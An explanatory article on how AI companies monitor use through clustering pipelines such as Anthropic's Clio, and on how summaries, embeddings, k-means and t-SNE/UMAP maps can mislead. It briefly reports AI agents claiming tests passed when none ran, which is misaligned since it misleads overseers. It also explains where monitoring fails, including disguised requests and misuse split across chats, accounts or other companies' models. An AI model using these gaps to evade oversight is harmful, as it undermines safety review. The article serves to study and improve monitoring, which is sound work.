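# How reliable is clustering-based monitoring of AI use and behaviour?

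## How AI companies group conversations to see how their systems are used

Clustering-based monitoring lets an AI company find out what people do with its systems without staff reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation in a sentence or two. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, an algorithm sorts the lists into groups, and a language model names each group. Staff then look at the groups' names and sizes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built the best-documented system of this kind. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail, including the wording of its prompts.

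Several research groups now apply much the same method to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The results are easy to misread because the clustering algorithm returns groups even when the data has no real groups, and a fluent name makes each one look like a finding.

### Why a company would cluster

Users send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Tamkin and colleagues also raise two concerns about human review: people share private and business matters with chatbots, and reviewers may have to read repetitive and distressing material.

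A classifier would deal with both the privacy problem and the volume problem. It is a program that checks messages for something specified in advance, such as a request for help building a weapon. It can run on every message, and nobody has to read the ones it passes. But it can't find a harm that nobody thought to look for. Tests before release have the same limit, since testers have to think of a danger before they can test for it. Having people read the messages that classifiers passed would fill this gap, but it would bring back both problems.

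A clustering algorithm groups similar conversations without predefined categories. The groups are named afterwards, and an analyst scans the names for anything unexpected.

Clusters are harder to check than a classifier's output. A classifier has a definition, so people can label a few hundred conversations by hand and count its errors. A cluster is defined only after the algorithm has grouped the conversations, and its name just describes what is in it. People can check whether a conversation fits that name, but the only rule for membership is distance, so they can't check whether it belongs in the cluster in any sense that matters to a safety team.

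In practice, companies combine the two methods. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic asked a model whether each conversation related, even loosely, to US politics or voting, and then clustered the ones that got a yes. This kept the analysis on topic without requiring Anthropic to decide in advance which uses to look for.

### One conversation on its way through Clio

For example, a user who runs a bakery in Leeds might ask Claude for a spreadsheet formula that adds up each employee's hours. Once it works, she might ask for a polite email telling the staff that their shifts have changed.

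If her conversation is sampled, Clio first extracts its facets, which are attributes such as the user's request, the language or a concern score from 1 to 5. Ordinary code can count the turns. For the other facets, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the conversation and answers a set question. For the request facet, the question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and the prompt asks for at most two sentences with no names or other proper nouns. The answer leaves out Leeds and might be "The user's overall request is to total staff hours in a spreadsheet and write an email about a new schedule." Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, of which $45 was for facet extraction.

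The rest of the clustering uses only that sentence. Clio uses a public model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to turn it into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text. These numbers give the summary a position in a 768-dimensional space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The baker's summary probably lies between the spreadsheet questions and the workplace emails. If the analyst had asked about the user's prompting style instead of the request, the summary would have been different, and the same conversation would have had different neighbours.

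Clustering comes next. A clustering, or partition, assigns every item in a dataset to one of several groups, the clusters. Clio mainly uses k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. The analyst chooses k, the number of clusters to make. For points x₁ to xₙ and centres c₁ to cₖ, the aim is to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{1\le j\le k}\lVert x_i-c_j\rVert^2$$

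In words, it is the mean squared distance from a point to its nearest centre. Finding the best centres is impractical for large datasets, so programs start from k provisional centres and alternate two steps. They assign each point to its nearest centre, then move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. Neither step can increase the mean squared distance, so the procedure eventually settles, but it may settle on an arrangement that is not the best one. The result can depend on the starting centres, which are usually random. The seed is the number that fixes an algorithm's random choices, including these.

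A small example shows how the seed, by setting the starting centres, can change the clusters. Five points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and k is 2. If the centres start at 1 and 2, the point at 1 is first assigned to one centre and the other four points to the other, which moves to their mean, 3.5. The point at 2 is now nearer to the centre at 1, so it switches. The centres move to 1.5 and 4, and the procedure settles on the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. If the centres start at 4 and 5 instead, it ends with {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Both results have a mean squared distance of exactly 0.5, so neither is better by the objective. Because the points are evenly spaced, the middle point's cluster depends only on the starting centres.

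Conversations seem to resemble those five points. Tamkin and colleagues write that k-means works surprisingly well for finding neighbourhoods in what is "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", meaning that the types shade into one another without clean breaks. The baker's conversation may well fall where two types blend, but k-means assigns every point to exactly one cluster. If it puts her conversation with the spreadsheets, her email won't be counted among the emails.

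Anthropic adjusts the number of clusters, k, to the size of the dataset, and k can be many thousands. The company keeps the exact values secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster.

Clio names the cluster by giving a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 summaries drawn at random from inside it and, for contrast, 50 from just outside. The model writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, in this case perhaps "Build and fix spreadsheet formulas for business tasks". In a large cluster, the baker's summary is unlikely to be in the sample, so the name describes her conversation only to the extent that it resembles the sampled ones.

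Thousands of names are still too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions and runs k-means again to get batches of about 40 clusters, which fit into a prompt. Claude proposes broader categories for each batch, removes duplicates across batches, assigns every cluster to a parent category and then renames each parent to match the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats until the top level is short enough. In the cost estimate, 1,000 clusters are grouped into 100 categories and then into 10.

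The top level of such a tree can be very broad. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a model. The two conversations were in quite specific base clusters, one about philosophical questions and one about language model development, but both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

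Finally, Clio displays the result as a tree and as a zoomable map. An analyst can colour the map by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish or the share that Claude refused. The map is a flattened picture of the 768 dimensions. It is made separately and does not affect which cluster a conversation belongs to.

### Research runs and safety runs

When Clio is used for research, it discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Analysts can see the remaining clusters but cannot read the conversations in them.

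Anthropic's customer help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes "a different version of Clio" for safety work, whose results staff can link back to individual accounts. Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check in these runs, and restricts the results to a small number of authorised people. When a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers open the conversations behind it. The company says it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. This seems the only defensible policy, since a user like the baker can be placed in a cluster because of half of what she asked.

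The difference between the two kinds of run matters a great deal for the reliability of a finding. A safety analyst who doubts a cluster can read the conversations in it, but a researcher or a member of the public reading a chart sees only the cluster's name and percentage and has no way to check them.

### Summaries of summaries

Another method looks for harms that no classifier was built to detect, and it doesn't use embeddings. When Anthropic let Claude operate a computer desktop in October 2024, its safety staff worried about acts that are harmless individually but can be harmful in aggregate. A user who has Claude click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A classifier that scores each click separately could not distinguish the two.

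*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a method with two stages. First, a model compresses each interaction into a structured summary of a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The original interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, plus screenshots. Hundreds of summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and a model writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms, assigns a harm category and cites particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them.

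Members of the safety team compared interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Reports on whole patterns of use are harder to grade, and Sumers and colleagues say only that reviewers found them highly reliable in practice. One result supports the open-ended design. The system flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which its written list of harms did not explicitly cover.

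Grouping by account avoids the problems of k-means because there is no need to choose k or draw borders between clusters. But misuse spread thinly over many accounts never appears together in one report. Sumers and colleagues therefore treat Clio, which looks broadly across users, as a complement. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026) describes another way to find such misuse, which is to cluster agent sessions from different accounts as they arrive and have a language model examine a cluster once it grows large enough.

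### What has changed since 2024

Outside researchers have designed studies using Clio, which is now called Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) reported in August, groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only the aggregated results.

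The core method is the same as before. Claude answers questions about each conversation, the system embeds the open-ended answers, and k-means groups them. The system counts answers to multiple-choice and numerical questions without clustering them. The advice on how to read the output has changed. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic warns that open-ended clusters "are not discrete", that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings, and that a difference in size between clusters may reflect randomness in the model's wording. The company now recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to see what each category consists of. It also estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics.

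Anthropic's economic reports have moved some way in this direction. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude specific questions about each transcript, such as whether the use was for work, study or private life. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that sorts what Claude produced into more than 30 types. The company still clusters requests, but it now samples conversations continuously instead of in seven-day periods and tracks the clusters hour by hour. Recipe requests peak at about 6 p.m., and on April 14, a day before the US tax deadline, tax-related clusters were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

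### Who else groups conversations, and how

OpenAI publishes figures on ChatGPT use by category rather than by cluster. Its Signals page shows the topics of messages, and whether users were asking a question or wanted something done, for a sample running from July 2024 to September 2026. An automated classifier assigns the categories, and OpenAI adds calibrated noise to the published totals to protect individuals. Like other uses of classifiers, this method misses whatever the categories leave out.

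*Urania* (2025), by researchers at Google, keeps Clio's general plan, including k-means, and adds a formal privacy guarantee. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), also at Google, dropped embeddings altogether in *CALLIOPE*. They call the usual design "arguably convoluted and lossy" because it has a model write a rich summary, compresses that summary into a fixed-length list of numbers, and then has a model guess what the resulting groups have in common. In Calliope, a model writes a summary and a few keywords for each document, the system counts the keywords, and a model proposes topics from the most frequent ones. A model then assigns each summary to a topic or to none.

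The complaint about lost information is fair, but Calliope still has the underlying problem. It does not use k-means, so it has no starting centres. Instead, a language model sets the number of topics and the boundaries between them, and a different prompt could change both.

Work on agents has a more practical aim, mostly to find faults. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system from the company Rival Research that clusters single steps of an agent's work (a message, a tool call or a tool's reply). In its simplest mode, Taxi runs k-means on the embedded steps and uses a language model only to name the clusters. This makes it practical to process millions of steps, and engineers can look for an agent that repeats a useless action across thousands of runs without raising an error. According to Dar, products such as Docent, LangSmith Engine and the open-source Laminar instead rely on a language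 model to read every run or a sample of runs. Taxi assigns new steps to the nearest existing cluster, and Dar acknowledges the risk that an old set of clusters forces "a stale lens on new data".

*TraceDance* (2026) uses grouping as a first step in developing tests. The researchers set aside 10,000 sessions from each of two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. One model extracted behaviour that looked undesirable, and a stronger model grouped equivalent findings into families. The researchers then picked recurring families by hand, wrote an exact specification for each, and reviewed it along with the cases it retrieved. They kept 28 families for evaluation, including retrying a failed action unchanged and claiming that tests passed when no test had run. Unlike a raw cluster, each of these families has a definition that others can apply to new sessions.

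### Three kinds of claim

People draw quite different conclusions from clusters, and the conclusions need different evidence.

An existence claim says that some pattern of use or behaviour occurs. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the company identified a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. The cluster gave investigators a lead, and the evidence for the network is what they found when they looked into the accounts. The claim that the network existed would therefore still hold if a different random seed had split the cluster in two.

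A prevalence claim is about how common a pattern is, or how its share has changed. For example, Anthropic reported that "Web and mobile application development" made up over 10% of one million Claude conversations from October 2024. That figure depends on the category's boundaries, because a conversation with someone who asks about a database while building a website could be counted in this category or a neighbouring one. Prevalence also depends on the sampling method. Anthropic drew conversations at random for this figure, but for its comparison of languages it drew Claude's individual replies, which gives long conversations more weight.

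An absence claim is a claim that a pattern does not occur or is rarer than some bound. For example, a company might launch a new feature, cluster the first week's traffic, find no cluster about fraud and announce that nobody is using the feature for fraud. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's results cannot support this inference. A summary may miss the point of a conversation, an abuser may disguise the request, and a single case of extreme misuse will not form a cluster, however serious it is.

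Artefacts threaten such claims, especially claims about prevalence. An artefact is a group or difference that results from a choice in the analysis and disappears when the analyst makes another reasonable choice. These choices include the question put to the summarising model, the embedding model, the seed, the number of clusters (k), the model that names the clusters and the filter that removes small ones. Suppose a cluster of "shift-change announcements for small businesses" appears in the baker's data and doubles in size from one month to the next. If changing the seed makes that cluster dissolve into general workplace email, the doubling was an artefact, even though the baker did write to her staff.

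## From a conversation to a point: summaries, embeddings and maps

The analyst settles which conversations count as similar before running k-means. The question given to the summarising model determines what each summary mentions, and the embedding model determines how far apart two summaries lie. K-means only divides the resulting points into groups. An analyst who suspects a bad random seed can try another, but rerunning k-means won't correct a one-sided summary, because every run uses the same summaries.

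### The question decides what counts as alike

Suppose a company wants to sort three chats. In the first, a user asks in one line for a French translation of a bread recipe. In the second, a user explains over several paragraphs how she mixed, proved and baked a loaf, and asks why it collapsed. In the third, a user describes a quarrel with his landlord at similar length, and asks for a French translation of a letter to the landlord.

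| Question for the summarising model | Chats that end up together | Chat on its own |
|---|---|---|
| What is the topic? | The recipe and the collapsed loaf | The letter |
| What task does the user want done? | The recipe and the letter (both translations) | The collapsed loaf |
| What is the user's prompting style? | The collapsed loaf and the letter (both with long background) | The recipe |

Any of the possible pairs can be the similar one, depending on the question. More data wouldn't show which question is right, since that depends on what the company wants to know.

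A WildChat example from Tamkin and colleagues shows the effect on real data. A user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' grievances against England. Clio summarised this as a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies, and put it in a cluster of multiple-choice questions on history and politics. The category one level up doesn't mention history and covers multiple-choice questions on "various subjects". If the analyst had asked for the topic, Clio would presumably have grouped the conversation with others about the colonial period.

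Grading a clustering against known labels has the same problem. Cohen and colleagues give the example of film reviews labelled by whether the reviewer liked the film. A clustering that sorted the reviews perfectly by genre could score badly against those labels, even though it would be exactly what someone interested in genre wanted.

Researchers sometimes use this effect of the summary on purpose. *TRACE* (2026) looks for principles for research teams that work with AI by collecting 2,139 actions of software teams from published papers. The actions had 1,569 different names, so a language model rewrote each one as a plain sentence about what it does, leaving out the practice's name, the tools and anything specific to software. After that, "code review in GitHub" and "checking a draft analysis" count as the same kind of action. This suits the paper's purpose, but it makes the data useless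 for studying how teams use GitHub.

*TRACE* also tests how much the summaries depend on the model that writes them. A second model summarised a random tenth of the actions, and the researchers compared the summaries by cosine similarity, which measures how close two embeddings are and has a maximum of 1. The two models' summaries of the same action averaged 0.84, against 0.55 for summaries of different actions, so changing the model made much less difference than changing the action. But both models followed the same instruction, so the test doesn't show how much a different instruction would change the groups.

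### What summaries leave out

Clio's short summaries can distort even a one-line request. Another WildChat user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. The summary describes a clip about "digital marketing", so the embedding model had no information about video, and the conversation ended up under digital marketing strategies at the top level. The summary of the philosophical question from the previous section instead adds examples the user never mentioned (time, money, rights and beauty). These probably came from the assistant's reply, and they affect which conversations lie nearby.

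Summaries leave out more of long conversations. When Anthropic staff checked summaries by hand, the main failure was that summaries of long chats with several topics omitted some of the requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, if there were any. That bias is sensible for a safety team, but it distorts counts of ordinary uses. For example, a conversation in which someone asks for help with a cover letter, a curry and a forged reference is likely to be counted as forgery and left out of the statistics on cooking.

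Tamkin and colleagues also note that a summarising model can misread or miss things such as slang, sarcasm and recent news. A user who writes "lovely, my boss wants me to work Christmas again, help me thank him properly" may want a resignation letter, but a literal summary would put the chat in a cluster with requests for thank-you notes.

Intent is even harder to detect when someone spreads it over many chats. A person could ask for each part of a harmful project in a separate conversation, so that every summary describes something harmless. Clio embeds conversations one at a time, and nothing in the embeddings links those points to each other. Summarising by account, as Sumers and colleagues do, can recover the pattern if the person keeps to one account, but not if they take some of the requests to another company's model.

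An analyst can avoid the summariser's mistakes by embedding the conversation itself. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, embeds the first ten exchanges of each conversation, on the grounds that people usually establish their task early. Each conversation becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. But these numbers also reflect things other than the task, such as greetings, pasted documents and the assistant's formatting habits. *Urania* gives this as the reason to summarise first, which puts conversations with similar content but different structure closer together.

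Embedding conversations without summarising them still requires choosing which text to embed. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, embeds five versions of every conversation: the first user message, the first assistant message, all the user's messages, all the assistant's messages, and the whole exchange. Different versions place different conversations close together, just as summaries that answer different questions do.

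### How a sentence becomes 768 numbers

Clio's embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, first splits a summary into tokens. It then computes a list of numbers for each token based on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" than next to "loan". Finally, it averages these lists into one, which is called mean pooling. The model's developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of related texts, adjusting it so that paired texts ended up close together. "Similar" therefore means roughly "the kind of texts that went together in the training data". An analyst can't tell what the individual numbers mean by looking at them.

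There are two common ways to compare embeddings. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity looks only at direction. It treats each embedding as an arrow from the origin and measures the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The arrows (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way, so their cosine is 1, the maximum, although their tips are 2 apart. Many systems remove this disagreement by scaling every arrow to length one. Then

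$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$$

and both measures put neighbours in the same order. The formula also helps with reading reported cosines. A pair with a cosine of 0.84, the *TRACE* average for two versions of one action, lies 0.57 apart. A pair with a cosine of 0.55, the average for unrelated actions, lies 0.95 apart. The unrelated pair is less than twice as far apart as the matching one.

Such narrow margins are typical of spaces with many dimensions. Imagine two random points whose coordinates are all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate adds 2 to their squared distance on average, with a variance of 8. Over D coordinates, the squared distance has a mean of 2D and a standard deviation of √(8D), so its spread relative to the mean is

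$$\frac{\sqrt{8D}}{2D}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}$$

Suppose points are placed at random, with each coordinate drawn independently from the same normal distribution. In 2 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two points is 100% of the mean, so some pairs are far closer together than others. In 768 dimensions it is about 5%, so nearly all points are about equally far apart. Real embeddings are less extreme, because their coordinates are correlated and related texts lie closer together. Still, a text's nearest neighbours are often only slightly closer than other texts, so a modest change in the wording or the model can change which texts are nearest.

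### Length, wording and language

Embedding models process text only up to a fixed number of tokens and discard the rest. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, ran ten models on the titles and abstracts of 500,000 scientific papers. All-mpnet-base-v2, which has a limit of 384 tokens, truncated 20% of the texts, and a smaller model with a limit of 256 tokens truncated almost half. Clio's summaries fit easily, at about 100 tokens by Anthropic's estimate, so any loss of content from a long chat happens earlier, in the summariser. In a pipeline that embeds whole conversations with a low token limit, the embedding would reflect only the start of a long chat.

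Wording affects clustering because an embedding does not separate a text's meaning from its wording. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) reports that clusters of statement embeddings often followed keywords and were less informative than the researchers had hoped. Clio's prompt reduces this problem by making the summaries uniform, but it also starts every summary of a request with the same nine words, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". Since the embedding model averages over all tokens, this shared opening probably brings the summaries closer together and makes the distances between them depend less on the words that distinguish them.

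Clio's summariser writes in English, whatever the language of the conversation. Without that step, an embedding model trained mostly on English might put a Japanese question about elder care closer to other Japanese text than to the same question in English. The risk moves to the summariser, which may understand some languages less well than others. *RAILS* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to group customer-support messages, reports that weaker models sometimes put non-English messages in the category for messages without content.

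### What happens when only the embedding model changes

Treny Ortega's experiment is the clearest test of this. He kept the papers the same and changed only the model. When he represented each of 26 disciplines by the average position of its papers, the models placed the disciplines in similar relation to one another. But when he took a single paper and listed the 25 closest papers from the same discipline and five-year period, two models agreed on only eight of them on average.

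An overlap of eight papers out of 25 is far above chance. Even in the smallest of these groups, which had 2,165 papers, two random lists of 25 would share only about 0.3 papers on average. So the models do pick up some of the same real similarities, but they disagree about most of a paper's nearest neighbours, and small clusters are made up of near neighbours. Giving a model only the titles also changed much of each list.

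He also asked which of two disciplines has the more widely spread papers. Models could give opposite answers, and each could give the same answer again when he drew different papers, so repeating the analysis on new data would not have exposed the disagreement. The same problem could easily affect claims about conversations, such as that coding conversations are more varied than writing conversations.

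In other experiments too, the broad results were more stable than the details. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) maps the output of several language models. Switching to another embedding model left the map much the same, with OpenAI's open models still concentrated on science and technology and Llama on the liberal arts. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) uses embeddings to score several methods of describing clusters. Replacing all-mpnet-base-v2 with a model from OpenAI changed the scores but left the ranking of the methods similar.

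Exact percentages are less robust to the choice of embedding model. *From Outliers to Topics in Language Models* (2025) follows news articles that at first belong to no topic, and counts how many join one as more articles arrive. For November 2020, the share was 65% with one embedding model and 100% with another. The paper calls the early results "largely consistent" across models, which is fair if the question is whether most of these articles joined a topic, but anyone quoting the percentage would have to say which model produced it.

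Changing the text can also change the clusters, even when the embedding model stays the same. In *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026), clustering MPNet embeddings of scientific abstracts gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.47 against the papers' true categories (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance gives). To improve the clustering, the researchers added short factual statements extracted from the abstracts, but the index fell to 0.40.

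None of these experiments used conversation summaries. Models might agree more on two-sentence summaries in a standard form than on scientific abstracts, because the summaries vary less in style, or they might agree less, because the summaries contain fewer words. I don't know which, but a company could find out cheaply by embedding the same summaries with different models, since embedding accounts for almost none of the cost of a run. Until then, a change of model seems unlikely to overturn the finding that coding is among the largest uses of Claude, but it could well change which conversations fall in a cluster of a few dozen.

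Even an embedding model near the top of a leaderboard may group texts in ways that the people concerned wouldn't. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranks models by how well each matches these people's associations, and compares this with the models' ranking on a general Danish benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.62.

An analyst also can't pick a model by scoring how geometrically neat its clusters are. Cohen and colleagues point out that these scores use the same embeddings as the clustering, so they tend to be good whether or not the clusters are useful.

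*RAILS* describes a system that relies less on embeddings, using them only to suggest a few existing labels for each message. A language model then picks one of these or invents a new label. Across six public datasets, changing the embedding model moved the average agreement with the reference labels by at most about one point out of 100, while changing the language model moved it by several points.

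### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

People can't visualise 768 dimensions, so analysts reduce them to two, most commonly with t-SNE or UMAP. Both programs are designed to keep each point's neighbours close by. They aren't designed to preserve distances in general, which no two-dimensional map could do.

t-SNE works in three steps. First, it turns distances into probabilities. For each point i, every other point j gets a share of i's attention that shrinks quickly with distance:

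$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{m\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_m-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The program chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. The width is therefore smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones.

Second, the program places all the points on a flat map and computes their similarities there with another formula, proportional to 1/(1 + d²) for two points at distance d. Third, it reduces the mismatch between the two sets of similarities by moving points closer together if they are too far apart on the map and further apart if they are too close. The program stops when no small movement improves the fit, and many different arrangements can meet that condition.

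UMAP does something similar with a network. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, then arranges the points so that linked ones attract and others repel. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025) explains its main settings: n_neighbors balances local against global structure, min_dist sets how tightly points can pack, and n_components sets the number of dimensions in the result. Clio's map uses 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0. The zero minimum distance puts no limit on how tightly points can pack, which makes the islands look compact.

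These mechanics make the most striking features of a map, the sizes of its islands and the gaps between them, the least trustworthy. An island's size is a poor guide to the variety inside it because each point has its own scale, so a tight group of near-identical requests and a loose group of varied ones can cover similar areas. The gaps are unreliable because both methods only weakly constrain the distance between groups that have few neighbours in common.

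UMAP can also produce different maps from the same data with the same settings. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows two such maps, and a class of points lies in the middle of another class in only one of them.

### Islands without groups

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows how badly a map can mislead. Its main argument rests on the fact that adding the same number to every squared distance leaves the probabilities in the formula above unchanged. For example, if a point has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 3, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both squares makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by only 0.4%. The probabilities stay the same because the extra 1,000 multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by the same factor, which cancels.

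If an analyst adds a large constant to every squared distance in a whole dataset, all the points become nearly equally far apart, but t-SNE still draws the same map. Bergam and colleagues prove that any map t-SNE can produce, however clearly separated its clusters, could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for none, and a map that scores 1 can come from data with a score as close to 0 as one chooses.

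They then tried it on measurements of 2,638 single cells, building an impostor dataset with the same ranking of distances but much weaker separation. The impostor's map was almost indistinguishable from the real data's map. UMAP's map of the impostor also looked much the same, although the groups of points were in different places.

Another test started from 200 points that were all equally far apart, so the data had no groups. Changing the squared distances by at most 1% was enough to produce completely different maps, in both UMAP and t-SNE. The test shows that a reader can't rule out false islands from the map alone. It doesn't show that ordinary data often produces them, because Bergam and colleagues chose the changes deliberately. High-dimensional data is often close to this equal-distance case, as the 5% figure for 768 dimensions suggests.

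For safety work, the results on outliers may matter more. Bergam and colleagues took 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent. The fraudulent records stood apart from the rest in the original 30 dimensions, but t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones. Principal component analysis, an older method that projects data onto its directions of greatest variation, kept most of them separate. t-SNE starts by assigning every point neighbours, however far away they are, which pulls isolated points towards the rest. An analyst who scans a t-SNE map for a strange, isolated conversation may therefore miss it.

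A small number of added points can also break up real groups. In a t-SNE map of embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 specially placed points halved the silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause similar damage, because t-SNE placed them in the existing clusters.

### In defence of maps

There are still fairly good reasons to use these maps. Earlier theorems, which Bergam and colleagues accept, prove that when the data contains well-separated groups, t-SNE shows them as separate islands. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) proposes an alternative but accepts that t-SNE and UMAP tend to separate existing clusters well. t-SNE's insensitivity to added distance can also help, because random noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE ignores that amount, so it can show real groups that the raw distances almost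 hide.

An island is therefore a reasonable place to start looking. An analyst who notices a dense patch on Clio's map can open its clusters, read their names and, in a safety run, read the conversations. If the patch turns out to be an accident of the layout, the analyst has lost only a few minutes. Publishing the map is riskier, because readers may mistake the gaps for boundaries between kinds of use.

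### Clustering before or after the flattening

Since Clio's map is only for display, a distortion in it can mislead a viewer but can't change a cluster's size. Many other pipelines reduce the embeddings' dimensions before clustering, as BERTopic, a popular toolkit, does by default. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) applies BERTopic to posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The study uses the same embedding model as Clio, but it runs UMAP before sorting the posts into 150 clusters. Any false gap that UMAP creates can then become a boundary between two topics, each with its own name and percentage. *How People Use ChatGPT* also calls its method a BERTopic pipeline, but it runs k-means on the full embeddings.

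*MultiClaimNet* (2025), which groups fact-checked claims in many languages, found clustering algorithms highly sensitive to the embedding model unless the embeddings' dimensions were reduced first. Reduction had a mixed effect on quality in *A Manifold-Aware Topic Modeling Approach via Rank-Based Prototypes* (2026), which tests a method with and without UMAP on three collections of texts. For one version of the method, UMAP raised the share of texts that matched their cluster's main label by 0.06 on newspaper articles and 0.02 on newsgroup posts, and left it almost unchanged on scientific papers. But the topics' keywords became less coherent in all three collections.

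*RAILS* gives a reason for caution at larger scale. The system it replaced used UMAP to reduce embeddings to 16 dimensions and then HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups dense regions and leaves other points unassigned. On about 110,000 messages for each of four companies, the old system found between 1,063 and 1,297 clusters, although a food delivery service presumably gets a narrower range of complaints than an online shop. The new system, controlled by a language model, found from 534 clusters for food delivery to 1,259 for the shop. The old system's similar counts suggest that its settings influenced the number of clusters more than the messages did. For three of the four companies, it also left more than a third of the messages without a topic.

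*Organizational Structure and the Research of U.S. Library and Information Science Schools* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much UMAP's random seed affects clusters. The researchers used UMAP to reduce the embeddings of 15,934 publications to ten dimensions, then grouped them into 15 themes. Their clustering algorithm involves no randomness, so they could change only UMAP's seed. The new themes agreed with the original ones at an average adjusted Rand index of 0.73 (range 0.68 to 0.76). Changing the number of dimensions to anything from 5 to 50 made no more difference than changing the seed.

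Some themes were less stable than others. Across 34 reruns with other seeds or numbers of dimensions, the four least stable themes reappeared in 26% to 71% of them. One of the four was "Human-AI Interaction and Visualization", which contained 1,330 publications in the original run. The published table lists it as about 8% of the field, but readers could not tell from the table that another seed might not have produced this theme.

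## What a stable clustering shows and what it does not

A theme that disappears when the analyst changes the random seed, as "Human-AI Interaction and Visualization" often did in the library-science study, is doubtful. The mathematical case for doubting such a theme is much stronger than the case for trusting one that comes back every time. Given enough data, k-means can divide points that have no groups and put the boundaries in almost the same places on every run. Analysts in many fields still treat repeatability as evidence that a theme is real, and some use it to decide how many groups their data contains.

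### Why repeatability looked like a good test

An example in *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg's (2010) overview of the theory, shows the reasoning behind the test. The data has four compact groups, roughly at the corners of a square. If the analyst asks for two clusters, the algorithm can divide the square into left and right halves or into top and bottom halves. Neither division is better, so the result depends on chance details of the sample. If the analyst asks for five clusters, the algorithm has to cut one of the four groups in two, and which one it cuts also depends on the sample. Every sample gives the same result only when the analyst asks for four clusters. The analyst therefore clusters several samples with each of several values of k and keeps the k whose results vary least.

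Part of the appeal is that nobody has to define a cluster first. The test also works with any clustering algorithm.

To state it precisely, let S and S′ be two independent samples of n items from the same source, let C_k(S) be the clustering that the algorithm makes from S, and let d be a distance between clusterings. Instability is the expected distance:

$$\mathrm{Instab}(k,n)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(C_k(S),\,C_k(S')\big)\,\big]$$

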